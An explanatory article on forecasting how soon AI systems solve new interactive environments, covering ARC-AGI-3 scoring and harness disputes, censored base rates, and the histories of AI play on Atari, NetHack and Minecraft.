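# How Soon AI Systems Solve New Interactive Environments: The Track Record and Its Use in Forecasting

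## What counts as solving a new environment, and what a base rate is

An interactive environment is a game, program or simulation in which a system acts, sees the result and acts again. Researchers use these environments to test AI systems, and whenever a new one comes out, people forecast how soon a system will solve it. The waiting times differ widely. In June 2020, *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) introduced a research version of NetHack, a 1987 dungeon game that takes people years to master. The first recorded win by an agent built on a language model (a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next) came more than six years later, in September 2026, according to *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026). ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small puzzle games without instructions, came out in March 2026. One model had largely solved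 it by September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

A reasonable forecast on the day an environment is released depends on what result would count as solving it and which earlier environments make a fair comparison. Announcements that a system has "beaten" a game often omit the required result, so two people who agree on every fact can disagree about whether a forecast came true.

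### How an agent meets an environment

In every environment, the agent repeatedly receives an observation, chooses an action, and receives a new observation that reflects what the action did. At some point it also gets feedback, such as a reward, a score or a win. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a minimal version. The observation is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The agent can press one of at most five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell, and nothing moves while it deliberates. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal, so it has to work out how to win a level from changes in the grid.

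NetHack gives the agent much more to look at. Küttler and colleagues provide a map of 21 by 79 symbols, figures such as health and hunger, the latest message and the contents of the hero's pack. The agent chooses among 93 actions. To win, the hero must fetch an amulet from the bottom of more than 50 levels, carry it back out and offer it to a god. Players call this ascending. The program builds a new dungeon for every game, so memorising a route doesn't help.

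One way to prepare a system for such a game is to train it on the game itself. In reinforcement learning, a network starts out choosing moves more or less at random. Over an enormous number of games, the training algorithm adjusts the network to make the moves that precede rewards more likely. Küttler and colleagues trained their agents for a billion steps. In one configuration, the agents then reached the staircase to the next level in about 77% of games, which is still far from ascending. *BALROG* (2024), a set of games for testing language models, lists the reasons that agents learning NetHack from nothing do badly: rewards are rare, games are extremely long, chance plays a large part, and it is hard to tell which of many earlier moves led to a reward. An agent that never wins also gets no information about what winning involves.

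A language model plays from general knowledge instead. In *Playing NetHack with LLMs*, Jeurissen, Perez-Liebana and colleagues (2024) present what they describe as the first such agent for NetHack, with no training on the game. Software around the model, called the harness, gives it observations, keeps its notes and carries out the moves it chooses. The network usually does not change during play, so the model can use what it learned earlier in the game only if the harness passes that information back to it. The model's advantage is that it can draw on what people have already written about the game. NetHack has a comprehensive wiki and many strategy guides, and models trained on the public web have very probably absorbed much of both.

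A language model is a general-purpose system, meaning nobody wrote or trained it for the one environment under test. It can attempt both NetHack and an ARC-AGI-3 puzzle, whereas a network trained on a billion steps of NetHack could do nothing with the puzzle. A forecaster can therefore learn little about the next game from a specialized network's win.

### First-contact score and time to solution

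The first-contact score is a system's score on an environment that neither it nor its builders could prepare for. The time to solution is the time from the environment's release until any system first passes a stated threshold. People often confuse the two, and a hypothetical example shows why the distinction matters.

Suppose a studio releases a puzzle game of 40 levels on 1 January and counts the game as solved once a system completes 36. On that day a general-purpose model completes two levels, a first-contact score of 5%. In February a laboratory begins training a small network only on this game, and on 1 June, after about a hundred million plays, the network completes 38. The time to solution is five months, even though the general-purpose model still completes only two levels when retested that day.

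A forecaster who took the 5% to mean that the game would remain unsolved for years was wrong. Anyone who concludes in June that AI systems can now handle unfamiliar puzzles is also wrong. In the opposite case, a model might complete 30 levels on the first day, but no system would complete the last few for a decade.

The first-contact score belongs to one system on one occasion. Time to solution is the earliest success among all the systems that anyone tries, so it depends on money, attention and engineering as well as the models' ability. *Claude Opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* describes work from April to August 2026 on a home-made game that no model could finish. During those months, the developer gave the agent a map tool, a step for forming and revising hypotheses, and a record of causes and effects. After a last round of changes to the harness, a newer model completed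 the game overnight. The time to solution was four months, but that figure reflects one person's persistence as well as progress in models, and the account does not separate the two.

First contact is also harder to test once an environment is public, because builders can study it and later models may have read about it. Testers get around this by using games released after a model's training data ends. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol won a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. But the sequel presumably shares a good deal with its predecessor, which many people had written about, so it was only partly new to the model.

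### What a forecast question must fix

How long an environment took to solve depends on when the count starts. Language models first beat NetHack 39 years after the game's first release, but six years after the release of the research version. The Foundation previewed three ARC-AGI-3 games in July 2025, so developers had seen the format eight months before the full test was released. Whether an environment counts as solved can also depend on its version. A program named BotHack won NetHack in 2014 by pudding farming, a trick that let it amass the items it needed, and the game's developers later changed the rules to stop this. The prediction-market question *Will an artificial agent ascend in NetHack* therefore accepted only version 3.6.6 or later.

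The choice of threshold makes a larger difference. Küttler and colleagues would count their environment as solved once trained agents ascend ten times in a row, in dungeons they have not seen and with randomly drawn characters. In 2020 they thought this was out of reach for the foreseeable future. The September 2026 result met a much lower threshold, a single win with a well-chosen character. In *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026) describe the wins by both hand-written programs and AI models as narrow, with lucky dungeons and beginner-friendly roles. They were presenting their own company's search tool and had a reason to play down the competition, but one win is still far short of ten in a row. Difficulty settings matter too. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports that models win over 90% of games at the easiest setting and at most 20% at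 the hardest, so whether the game counts as solved depends on the setting named in the question.

"Human level" can mean the level of the average person or the human baseline that a test's makers choose for scoring systems, and the two can differ. For each level of ARC-AGI-3, the Foundation ranks only the people who finished it by the number of actions they took, and uses the upper median as the baseline. The score squares the ratio of the baseline's actions to the system's, so a system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% under these rules. Humans can solve 100% of the games collectively, since ten people tried each game and the Foundation considered only games that at least two of them completed. By OpenAI's estimate, a forecast that AI will match the average person therefore sets a target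 roughly fifty points lower than a forecast that it will match the baseline.

Whether a system counts as having solved an environment also depends on how many attempts it gets. A system that wins one game in five has a 49% chance of at least one win in three tries and an 89% chance in ten. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, argue that a single correct result proves nothing about an agent, since an agent that succeeds once may fail intermittently afterwards. They are right about reliability, but time to solution depends only on when the first success occurs. A question that uses this measure should at least specify how many failures may precede that success and whether the agent may save the game and reload after a mistake. Küttler and colleagues forbid reloading in tests.

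The harness alone can determine the outcome. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own memory management features. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize considers the standard harness the fair comparison between companies and holds that a future general intelligence should manage under those conditions. OpenAI argues that a test should use the settings with which developers actually run the model. Both positions are reasonable, and they lead to different forecasts. Comparing scores from different harnesses can mislead, as when the press compared Astra's 99.9% with an older OpenAI model's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points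 out that the older model was tested in the standard harness, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison.

A forecasting question must also specify whether post-release models count, meaning models trained after the environment or its format became public. They nearly always should for time to solution, since that forecast is mostly about waiting for better models. Their first-contact results are suspect, because test tasks, solutions or close copies may have contaminated the training data. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that, on an earlier ARC test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct number-to-colour code in its reasoning although the prompt never mentioned it. This suggests that the model was familiar with the format, though it doesn't prove that it had memorised any answers.

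Test makers guard against contamination by withholding a private set of environments from the public so that nobody can train on them. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones used to test outside models through their providers' servers, and 55 that the Foundation guards more tightly for its competition. The public games are deliberately easier and are a poor guide to the rest. In ARC Prize's (2026) review of the entries that won its first milestone prize, one entrant says that checks on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard results.

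A question that specifies all of this might be: will any general-purpose model, including post-release models, score at least 95% on the semi-private games in one complete run, with the standard harness, within six months of the full release? On the scores ARC Prize published in early September 2026, the answer for ARC-AGI-3 was no with the standard harness but yes with the provider's own.

### Base rates, reference classes and censored cases

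A base rate is the share of past cases in which an outcome occurred within a stated time, counting only cases the forecaster considers comparable (the reference class). If systems solved six of ten comparable environments within two years, the two-year base rate is 60%. A forecaster who knows nothing else about a new environment can start from that figure.

Most of the difficulty is in deciding which environments are comparable. For ARC-AGI-3, a forecaster in March 2026 could have used the earlier ARC tests, the first of which went unsolved from 2019 to 2024, but those are static puzzles with nothing to explore. Games used in AI research would have been a larger but less similar class. Restricting that class to games without instructions would have made it more similar but very small. Environments also attract different amounts of attention. ARC-AGI-3 came with a share of two million dollars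 in prizes, unlike a home-made adventure game.

Tests are already a selected sample before the forecaster chooses among them. El Filali and Bedar recommend that designers aim for a starting score between 0.1% and 10% for the best models, because a test on which those models already score 80% is no longer useful. Designers who follow this advice publish only tests that current systems fail. A base rate drawn from such tests applies to new tests of the same kind, but would be too pessimistic for an ordinary game bought from a shop.

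Some environments in any reference class will still be unsolved when the forecaster counts them. These cases are called censored, because the forecaster knows only a minimum time to solution. The example here uses five invented environments, counted on 1 January 2026, with each event on the first day of a month.

| Environment | Released | Solved | Months to solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 2020 | November 2020 | 10 |
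| B | January 2021 | September 2022 | 20 |
| C | January 2023 | July 2023 | 6 |
| D | January 2021 | not yet | more than 60 |
| E | July 2025 | not yet | more than 6 |

The three solved environments took 12 months on average, and two of them were solved within a year. D went unsolved through its first year, so the base rate for solving a new environment within a year is two in four, not the two in three we would get by counting only solved environments. E has been available for only half a year. If a system solves it by July, the rate becomes three in five, and if not, two in five. Including D and E changes the average more than the rate. Even if both were solved the day after the count, the mean time for all five would exceed 20 months.

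Dropping the unsolved cases removes slow ones, because the longer a case takes to solve, the more likely it is to be still unsolved. Counting D as solved at 60 months would still be too optimistic, and counting it as unsolvable would be too pessimistic. Statisticians have methods for censored cases like this, which use only the fact that the case took at least a certain time.

Leaving out unsolved environments can also make solve times appear to be falling when they aren't. In January 2026, a list of solved environments can include one released a year earlier only if it was solved within twelve months, while one from 2020 could have taken six years. Solve times on such a list therefore tend to be shorter for newer environments, whether or not systems have improved. El Filali and Bedar write that the life of a benchmark has shortened from years to months. They may well be right, and ARC-AGI-3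 supports their claim, but a list of solved benchmarks cannot establish it.

NetHack was itself a censored case when ARC-AGI-3 came out, because no language-model agent had a recorded win after five years and nine months. A forecaster who counted only games with a finishing date would have left it out. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra had achieved both results, less than three weeks apart. The waiting times differ widely almost entirely because of the release dates. The NetHack environment came out nearly six years before ARC-AGI-3, when models were weaker, while ARC-AGI-3 came out shortly before a model that could play it.

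## Atari games, 2012 to 2020

The Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, had more than 500 games, most of which had 2 to 4 kilobytes of code. In July 2012, *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced software that lets a program play these games through a single interface. The program receives the screen, 160 by 210 pixels in 128 colours, and outputs one of 18 joystick actions. The software also tracks the score and reports when a game ends.

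Bellemare and colleagues proposed the games as a test of general competence, the ability of one method to do well on many games without being tailored to any. They tuned their own learning methods on five games, then tested them on 50 others, chosen largely at random. The methods relied on hand-designed descriptions of the screen. They beat simple baselines, such as random play or repeating one action, on 40 of the 55 games. The best method for each game also outscored a human beginner on all five games in the paper's main comparison. But Bellemare and colleagues singled out Montezuma's Revenge, a game of exploring underground rooms, as needing planning far beyond the reach of such methods. They called competence across the whole range of games "attainable in a short time-frame" but gave no date.

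### How the deep Q-network learned

The first big advance came from the London company DeepMind. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) presented a method, soon known as the deep Q-network or DQN, that learns from only the screen and the score. A neural network takes the last four screens it has been shown, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. It needs more than one because a single screen doesn't show which way a ball is moving. For each available action, the network outputs a number called the Q-value, which estimates how much reward the agent will collect from then on if it takes that action and plays well afterwards. Later rewards count for less, because a reward is multiplied by a discount factor, γ, for each decision by which it is delayed. DeepMind set γ at 0.99 in the 2015 version.

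At first the Q-value estimates are meaningless and the agent acts entirely at random. Over the first million frames (screen images), the share of random actions falls to 10%. Otherwise the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. After every action the program records the situation, the action, the change in score and the situation that followed. It keeps about a million recent records, repeatedly draws 32 of them at random, and trains the network on them. The draw is random because consecutive frames are nearly identical, and training on them in order can make learning unstable.

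Each correction compares the network's current estimate, Q(s, a), with a target:

target = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here s is the situation, a the action, r the reward that followed and s′ the next situation. The maximum is the highest Q-value among the actions a′ available in s′. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between its estimate and the target. Suppose the network's estimate for moving left is 2 in Breakout, where a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The ball then breaks a brick for a reward of 1, and the best action in the next situation has a Q-value of 1.5. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 1.5, or about 2.5, so training raises the estimate. Over millions of corrections, the estimates also rise for the earlier moves that led to points. The 2015 version computes the targets with an older copy of the network, because targets that change with every correction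 can make the estimates diverge.

### Seven games, then 49

In 2013 DeepMind trained DQN for 10 million frames on each of seven games and compared it with an expert who had played each game for about two hours. It outscored the expert on three of them. Raw scores don't compare well across games, since a good score is 20 in Pong and many thousands in Seaquest. Researchers therefore use the human-normalised score, which puts random play at 0% and the human baseline at 100%:

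100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

In Breakout, random play scored 1.2, the expert 31 and DQN 168. DQN's normalised score is 166.8 divided by 29.8, or 560%. Normalised scores vary widely across the seven games.

| Game | Random play | Human expert | DQN | Human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 31 | 168 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | −3 | 20 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 368 | 470 | 128% |
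| Beam Rider | 354 | 7,456 | 4,092 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 3,690 | 581 | 11% |
| Q*bert | 157 | 18,900 | 1,952 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 28,010 | 1,705 | 6% |

The mean is 143%, the median 53% and the minimum 6%. DQN did worse than the expert on four of the seven games, but a reader who saw only the mean would conclude that it played better.

In February 2015, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues published the larger test in *Nature*, as *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*. They trained DQN on each of 49 games for 50 million frames, which the paper equates to about 38 days of play. The network saw only every fourth frame, so each game ran for roughly 200 million frames. This time the comparison was with a professional games tester. DQN exceeded 75% of the tester's score, the paper's threshold for human level, on 29 games. In Breakout it learned to dig a tunnel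 around the side of the wall so that the ball destroyed the bricks from behind.

DeepMind used the same learning procedure and settings for every game but trained a separate network for each one.

### Montezuma's Revenge and Go-Explore

Montezuma's Revenge was DQN's worst result among the 49 games, with a score close to that of random play. The first points come from a key on the far side of a room full of ladders, ropes and drops, where a wrong step kills the explorer. DQN finds rewards by acting at random until it happens to score. If reaching the key took 20 decisions and only one of the 18 actions were right each time, random play would succeed about once in 10^25 attempts. The real odds are better because many routes lead to the key, although those routes take far more than 20 decisions. Until the agent finds a reward, the update rule has no value to spread back to earlier states.

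One remedy was to give the agent an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, which researchers call intrinsic motivation. According to *Go-Explore* (2019), the best algorithms of this kind averaged around 11,500 points on Montezuma's Revenge by January 2019. They had therefore already passed the average human score used in this research, which is 4,753.

Go-Explore, developed at Uber, went much further by changing how the agent explores. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues argue in *First return, then explore* (2020) that earlier agents lost track of promising places they had reached, and that their random actions often prevented them from getting back. Go-Explore keeps an archive of the places it has visited, treating screens that look alike at low resolution as one place. It picks one of these places, returns to it by restoring a saved state of the game, takes 100 random actions, and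 adds anything new to the archive. Once this search has found high-scoring routes, a second phase trains a network to follow them even when the game does not respond exactly as before.

The trained networks averaged 43,791 points on Montezuma's Revenge. When the researchers also gave the search the explorer's room, position, keys and level, the average rose to 1.7 million, above the human world record of 1.2 million.

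Restoring a saved game is a large advantage, and it is not allowed in tests on the NetHack environment. Go-Explore used it only while searching and training, and the final networks played their test games without it. Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that returns to each place by playing the game instead of reloading. It averaged 97,728 points, again using the extra information about rooms and positions. Reloading reduced the computation the search needed, but the result did not depend on it.

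### Agent57 and the last games

Other agents did extremely well on most Atari games and failed completely on a few. DeepMind's MuZero, from 2019, had a mean normalised score of 5,662% on the standard set of 57 games, yet it passed the human baseline on only 51 of them. In Venture it did no better than random play. Besides exploration, delayed rewards were a problem. Skiing gives its reward at the end of the run, with a five-second penalty for each missed gate, so the agent has to connect a mistake near the top of the slope with a result much later. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 1,000 decisions away, about a minute of play, has almost no value. With a factor of 0.9999 it keeps 90% of its value, but DeepMind found that using such a high factor on every game made training unstable.

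*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) introduced an agent that adjusts its approach to each game. The agent learns 32 styles of play, which differ in how much weight they give to novelty and to distant rewards. A selection rule favours the styles that have recently earned the highest scores. In Skiing, it soon favoured those with a high discount factor, which give more weight to distant rewards.

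In March 2020 Agent57 became the first deep reinforcement learning agent to score above the human baseline on all 57 games. It passed the baseline on 51 of them within 5 billion frames per game, equivalent to two and a half years of play at the console's 60 frames a second. Skiing, the last, took 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of play, so the practice a single algorithm needed varied more than fifteenfold between games.

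### When was Atari solved?

The answer ranges from the day of release to almost eight years later, depending on the threshold.

| Threshold | First reported | Time since July 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Above a beginner's score on five selected games, using the best method for each | July 2012 | none |
| Above 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of 49 games | February 2015 | 2 years 7 months |
| Above the average human score on Montezuma's Revenge | by January 2019 | at most 6 years 6 months |
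| Above the human baseline on all 57 games with one algorithm | March 2020 | 7 years 8 months |

*Nature* received the DQN paper in July 2014, so AI had probably solved more than half of the games within about two years of the release. The rest took over five more years. Forecasts of when AI will "solve Atari" should therefore be quite different depending on whether that means the average game or the hardest game.

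The trend in average scores is also a poor guide to the trend on the hardest games, and vice versa. In the post that announced the agent, Puigdomènech, Piot and colleagues (2020) point out that average scores rose steadily from 2012 while scores on the hardest 5% of games hardly moved, and that agents from 2019 struggled with the same games as those from 2012. Anyone extrapolating from the averages would have expected agents to solve the whole set much earlier. But a forecaster in 2019 who looked only at the hardest games would have seen seven flat years and no sign that the last of them was about to be solved. When forecasting progress on a suite of tests, it is more useful to know how many are still below the threshold, and why, than to know either trend.

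### Objections to the Atari results

The human baseline is weak in many games. The professional tester practised each game for about two hours, then played rounds of at most five minutes with the sound off. The world record on Montezuma's Revenge is about 250 times the average human score. The baseline also depends heavily on who plays. In Seaquest, the 2012 beginner scored 156 and the 2013 expert scored 28,010, so DQN's 1,705 was about eleven times the beginner's score but only 6% of the expert's. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues concede that the baseline may understate what people can do, but defend it as a mark of reasonable performance. They also accept that algorithms remained far from the best possible play in some games.

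The human baseline is weaker in some games than in others. In Skiing, random play scores about −17,098, the human baseline is −4,337 and the best possible score is −3,272, so the human player covered 92% of the distance from random to perfect play. Skiing was the last game in which AI beat the human baseline, partly because its reward comes so late and partly because the human score was so hard to beat. The order in which AI passed the baseline is therefore only a rough ranking of how difficult the games are for machines.

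The original console had no source of randomness, and Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) warn in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that an agent can get a high score by memorising a good sequence of actions without learning to respond to what it sees. DeepMind had tried to prevent this in DQN's tests by varying the start of each game and mixing in 5% random actions. Machado and colleagues instead recommend sticky actions, in which the environment occasionally ignores the agent's choice and repeats its previous action, which disrupts a memorised sequence.

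Ecoffet and colleagues object that DeepMind tested Agent57 under easier, mostly deterministic conditions. They tested Go-Explore's trained networks with sticky actions and exceeded average human scores on eleven games, including all those that no earlier algorithm had beaten under that rule. They relied on earlier algorithms for the other 44 games in their set. Their objection is sound, although they were competing for the same milestone. The 2020 claim under the stricter rule was that each game could be played above the human average by some algorithm, whereas Agent57 showed that a single algorithm could do this on every game under the looser rule. The two results came within weeks of each other, so choosing one over the other barely changes the time to solution.

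The amount of practice is the most serious objection for anyone who wants to know how agents handle a new game. DQN had 38 days of play on each game and Agent57 had up to 41 years, while the tester had two hours. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) started from Agent57 and cut the experience needed to pass the baseline on all 57 games about 200-fold, to roughly 400 million frames. In Alien, its agent averaged about 41,000 points after 200 million frames, whereas Agent57 had averaged about 3,100 after a billion.

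Other researchers limit agents to 100,000 decisions per game, about two hours of play, on a set of 26 games. Under that limit, the 2021 agent EfficientZero achieved a median score slightly above the human baseline. This result answers much of the objection for the typical game, but the set leaves out Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, where exploration is hardest. Even two hours of training on a game is preparation for it, so none of these results is a first-contact score. Machado and colleagues had also urged researchers to exclude some games from tuning, as the original paper did, because later work did this inconsistently and sometimes tuned on every game.

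### Language models on Atari

Researchers have also tested language models that can read images, without training them on the games. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on seven games with rare rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the model identified the key as the goal, which random exploration cannot do, but consistently failed to carry out the necessary moves. In Freeway, Gravitar and Solaris, it matched or exceeded a descendant of DQN that had trained for hundreds of thousands of steps.

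In *AtariBench*, Fu, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 20 fast games. They gave each model the rules, paused the game while it chose its next actions, and scored ten 30-second runs per game. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 ranked highest among the models tested, which did not include GPT-6 Astra. But specialised networks came first on 14 of the 16 games for which they were available. The models often misjudged which way an object was moving, even though the pauses removed any need to think quickly. Fu and colleagues chose games that a person can understand from a 30-second clip, so the results have little bearing on long exploration.

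Neither study shows a general-purpose model above the human baseline on all 57 games. If the question requires a general-purpose model, Atari is still a censored case after more than fourteen years, although such models have been able to process images for only the last few of those years.

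## NetHack and Minecraft

Winning NetHack or finishing Minecraft takes much longer than the Atari rounds in DeepMind's human baseline, which a professional tester played for at most five minutes each. A winning game of NetHack can take hundreds of thousands of steps, according to *BALROG*. The AI agents that finished Minecraft in October 2026 needed more than a day. Both games also generate a new world every time. Researchers worked on each game for years before general-purpose models won both, less than a month apart.

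### What it takes to win NetHack

The hero in NetHack has one life, and a player whose hero dies starts again at the top of a new dungeon. *MiniHack the Planet* (2021), which introduced a kit for building small research tasks out of NetHack's parts, notes that five difficult final levels remain after the hero carries the amulet out of the dungeon. According to the NetHack Wiki, offering the real amulet on any high altar ends the game, but the hero ascends only if the altar belongs to the right god.

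The length of the game makes small risks matter. The game that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won in September 2026 lasted 37,140 turns. Suppose that a player runs the same risk of dying, d, on every turn. For an even chance of surviving that long, the risk must satisfy

(1 − d)^37,140 = 0.5, so d ≈ 0.693 / 37,140, or about 1 in 54,000.

An agent can look competent for a thousand turns of NetHack and still have almost no chance of winning. A player with a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying each turn survives the first thousand turns about 90% of the time but the whole game only about 2% of the time. This example assumes a constant risk, whereas real danger comes in bursts.

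*Dungeons and Data* (2022), which released a large collection of recorded NetHack games, estimates that NetHack games run ten to a hundred times longer than games of StarCraft II, a strategy game that AI researchers had also used as a test. The research version of NetHack from June 2020 could simulate such long games with little compute, but the agents that Küttler and colleagues trained in it succeeded only in the early stages of the game.

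### Earlier wins by bots

At least two hand-written programs had beaten NetHack before the research version came out. BotHack won in 2014 with its pudding-farming trick. In 2019, a bot called SWAGGINZZZ won by predicting the output of the game's random number generator. Ryan and colleagues note that this is still the fastest win on a popular public server, and that the developers quickly fixed the weakness it exploited.

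A forecaster who accepts any program and any version would therefore say that AI had solved NetHack more than five years before the test was released. That answer isn't very informative, because both methods stopped working. Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* that they knew of no bot that had won version 3.6.6, the one in the research environment.

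### The 2021 challenge

The contest ran from June to October 2021 as part of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Entrants could train an agent or write one by hand. The organisers received 631 submissions and played 4,096 games with each finalist's agent, rotating the hero's role, race and other traits so that nobody could specialise in one easy character. They ranked agents by wins and broke ties by median score. No agent won a game or came close, so the median score decided the ranking.

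Hand-written programs took the top three places. The winner, AutoAscend, had many separate strategies for tasks such as exploring a level, fighting and healing, along with rules for when one strategy should interrupt another. In a fight, it scored each of 34 possible actions and took the one with the highest score. It ate fresh corpses until it was full, ate stored rations when hungry, and prayed for help when fainting, unless it had prayed in the last 500 turns.

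AutoAscend's median score was nearly three times that of the best entry in the neural network track. That entry used a network mainly for fighting and fixed rules for the rest. Hambro and colleagues attribute the gap to planning and prior knowledge. A programmer who knows NetHack can write a routine for finding a particular town, whereas a learning agent has to discover by trial and error that going there is useful. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (2023) recorded which strategy AutoAscend was using at each step and trained networks on the records. This improved the networks, but making them larger did not close the gap with AutoAscend.

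Even AutoAscend, the winning program, was weak. Its median score across all characters was 5,300 points, only just above a beginner's, while human games that end in a win average nearly 7 million. Its scores depended heavily on character class. It scored over 30,000 in one in 20 of its games as a Valkyrie, a strong fighting class.

The score also rewarded play that did not necessarily bring agents closer to the amulet. Because the median depended heavily on weak characters, some entrants kept their heroes on the upper levels to protect them from dangerous monsters. This probably contributed to the large number that starved, and a hero who never goes down cannot win.

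### Language models, 2024 to 2026

Language models already knew much of what AutoAscend's programmers had written into their code, but at first they played worse than most beginners. BALROG tested them without training them on the game. It scores progress from 0% at the start to 100% for ascending, based on the hero's dungeon level or experience level, whichever gives the higher score. Scores in between reflect how often human players who got that far went on to win, so 2% does not mean the hero got 2% of the way down the dungeon.

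BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment* page lists OpenAI's o1-preview as the best of the models tested in 2024, with an average of 1.57% over five games. GPT-4o scored 0.37%, and its smaller version scored zero. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played the best single game, which ended on the third of the dungeon's more than 50 levels.

On 30 January 2026, Kenny wrote on his blog, *Vaguely Aligned*, that he had built a harness for NetHack and tried different models, all of which still struggled. He has played for years without winning himself. He says a model can explain a monster or an item perfectly well and then fail to apply that knowledge when it matters. At the time, he was convinced that a win would require a painstakingly hand-built harness.

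GPT-6 Astra won on 21 September, on its third recorded attempt. It played NetHack 3.6.7 as a dwarven Valkyrie on Hardfought, a public game server. The model had written the harness, and Kenny says he neither wrote nor read any of the code. The harness added some structure to the terminal's text, let the model send several actions at a time, used helper programs for tedious work, and kept notes in files instead of in one very long conversation. The agent could consult outside material, including the game's source code, so the win is not evidence about first contact, although serious human players often read the source too.

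The evidence is Kenny's account and a log from the server, which someone else runs. The log records that a hero of that name ascended after 37,140 turns. It doesn't show whether a model chose every move, so for that readers depend on Kenny and the records he published of all three runs. The log's file name seems to contain the game's start time, on 9 September. If so, the winning game took twelve days.

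The win came less than eight months after the January failures. Both the model and the harness had changed, and Kenny did not run the older models in the new harness, so how much each change contributed is unclear. The two explanations also overlap, because the model built the harness itself. A forecaster who expects better models should also expect some of them to build better harnesses, which would make the wait shorter than if people had to do all the engineering.

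### Minecraft diamonds, 2019 to 2023

Minecraft, first released in 2009, is a game of gathering materials and building in a world made of blocks. It doesn't have to end, so researchers have had to choose their own goals. The first popular one was finding a diamond. The player must cut down trees, make a table and a wooden pickaxe, dig stone, smelt iron for a better pickaxe, and then find a diamond deep underground without falling into lava. A person takes 20 to 30 minutes to do all this, according to *Google's AI Is Getting Really Good at Minecraft* (Shibu, 2025).

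Entrants in the MineRL contest at NeurIPS 2019 had to build an agent that could find a diamond in Minecraft. They received more than 60 million frames of recorded human play. Their agents saw a small image of the scene and their inventory, crafted items with single commands, and earned rewards for intermediate items such as the first pickaxe. But each agent could take only 8 million steps in the game and train for four days on one graphics processor, because the organisers wanted methods that learn from human examples instead of large amounts of practice. No agent found a diamond.

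In June 2022, OpenAI's Video PreTraining overcame the shortage of examples. OpenAI paid contractors to play for about 2,000 hours while it recorded their key presses and mouse movements. A network learned from these recordings to infer players' inputs from video. OpenAI used it to label about 70,000 hours of video from the internet, then trained a second network to imitate the players. After further training with rewards for each step towards a diamond pickaxe, the agent found diamonds in about 20% of ten-minute games and made the pickaxe in 2.5%. It played from the screen image using mouse and keyboard controls, as a person does.

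DeepMind's DreamerV3 obtained a diamond in Minecraft in January 2023 without human examples. It learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action, and practises largely on those predictions instead of in the game. According to ZME Science's *Google's AI Mastered Minecraft Without Being Taught*, DreamerV3 received small rewards for progress toward the diamond. DeepMind also made blocks break much faster than in the ordinary game, because an agent that acts at random rarely hits the same block for long enough to break it.

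When the work appeared in *Nature* in 2025, the press reported that Dreamer had learned in nine days to find diamonds as quickly as a skilled player. But DeepMind replaced the world at least every 30 minutes, so any diamond Dreamer found had to take less time than that, and the speed doesn't show how often it succeeded. In the 2023 experiments, Dreamer found at least one diamond in 24 of 40 training runs, and it found diamonds in 50 games in total. Each run lasted 100 million steps and each game at most 36,000, so there were at least 111,000 games and the success rate over all of training was below 0.05%. Dreamer improved as it trained, so its final rate was higher. Finding diamonds was impressive, but Dreamer couldn't do it reliably.

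A few months later, in 2023, Nvidia connected the language model GPT-4 to Minecraft in a system called Voyager. It read information about the game as text instead of looking at the screen. It acted by writing small programs, and saved the ones that worked for later use. Interesting Engineering's *Nvidia’s GPT-4 powered bot in Minecraft outperforms all other AI agents* reports that Voyager built tools up to 15 times faster than earlier agents. It made a diamond tool in one of its three runs.

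### Killing the Ender Dragon

For most players, finishing Minecraft means the harder task of killing the Ender Dragon, after which the credits roll. The player has to collect special items in a second world, the Nether, use them to find and open a portal in an underground stronghold, and then fight the dragon in a third world, the End.

On 15 October 2026 Google DeepMind published *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, which describes a run that did all of this. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) placed four copies of Google's newest model in a randomly generated world on Easy difficulty and told them to defeat the dragon. The agents took 27 hours and 14 minutes, wrote 2,783 programs, and died 605 times.

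DeepMind did not train the model specially for the run, but it already knew about Minecraft from its general training data. Each agent acted through Mineflayer, an open-source library for writing Minecraft bots. The agent wrote a short program, for instance to walk to a place and mine the nearby iron, then read the result and wrote the next one. Infobae's *Gemini de Google logra terminar Minecraft después de 27 horas* (2026) reports that each program covered 33.5 seconds of play on average. The agents also exchanged 229 chat messages and kept shared notes about the library's faults.

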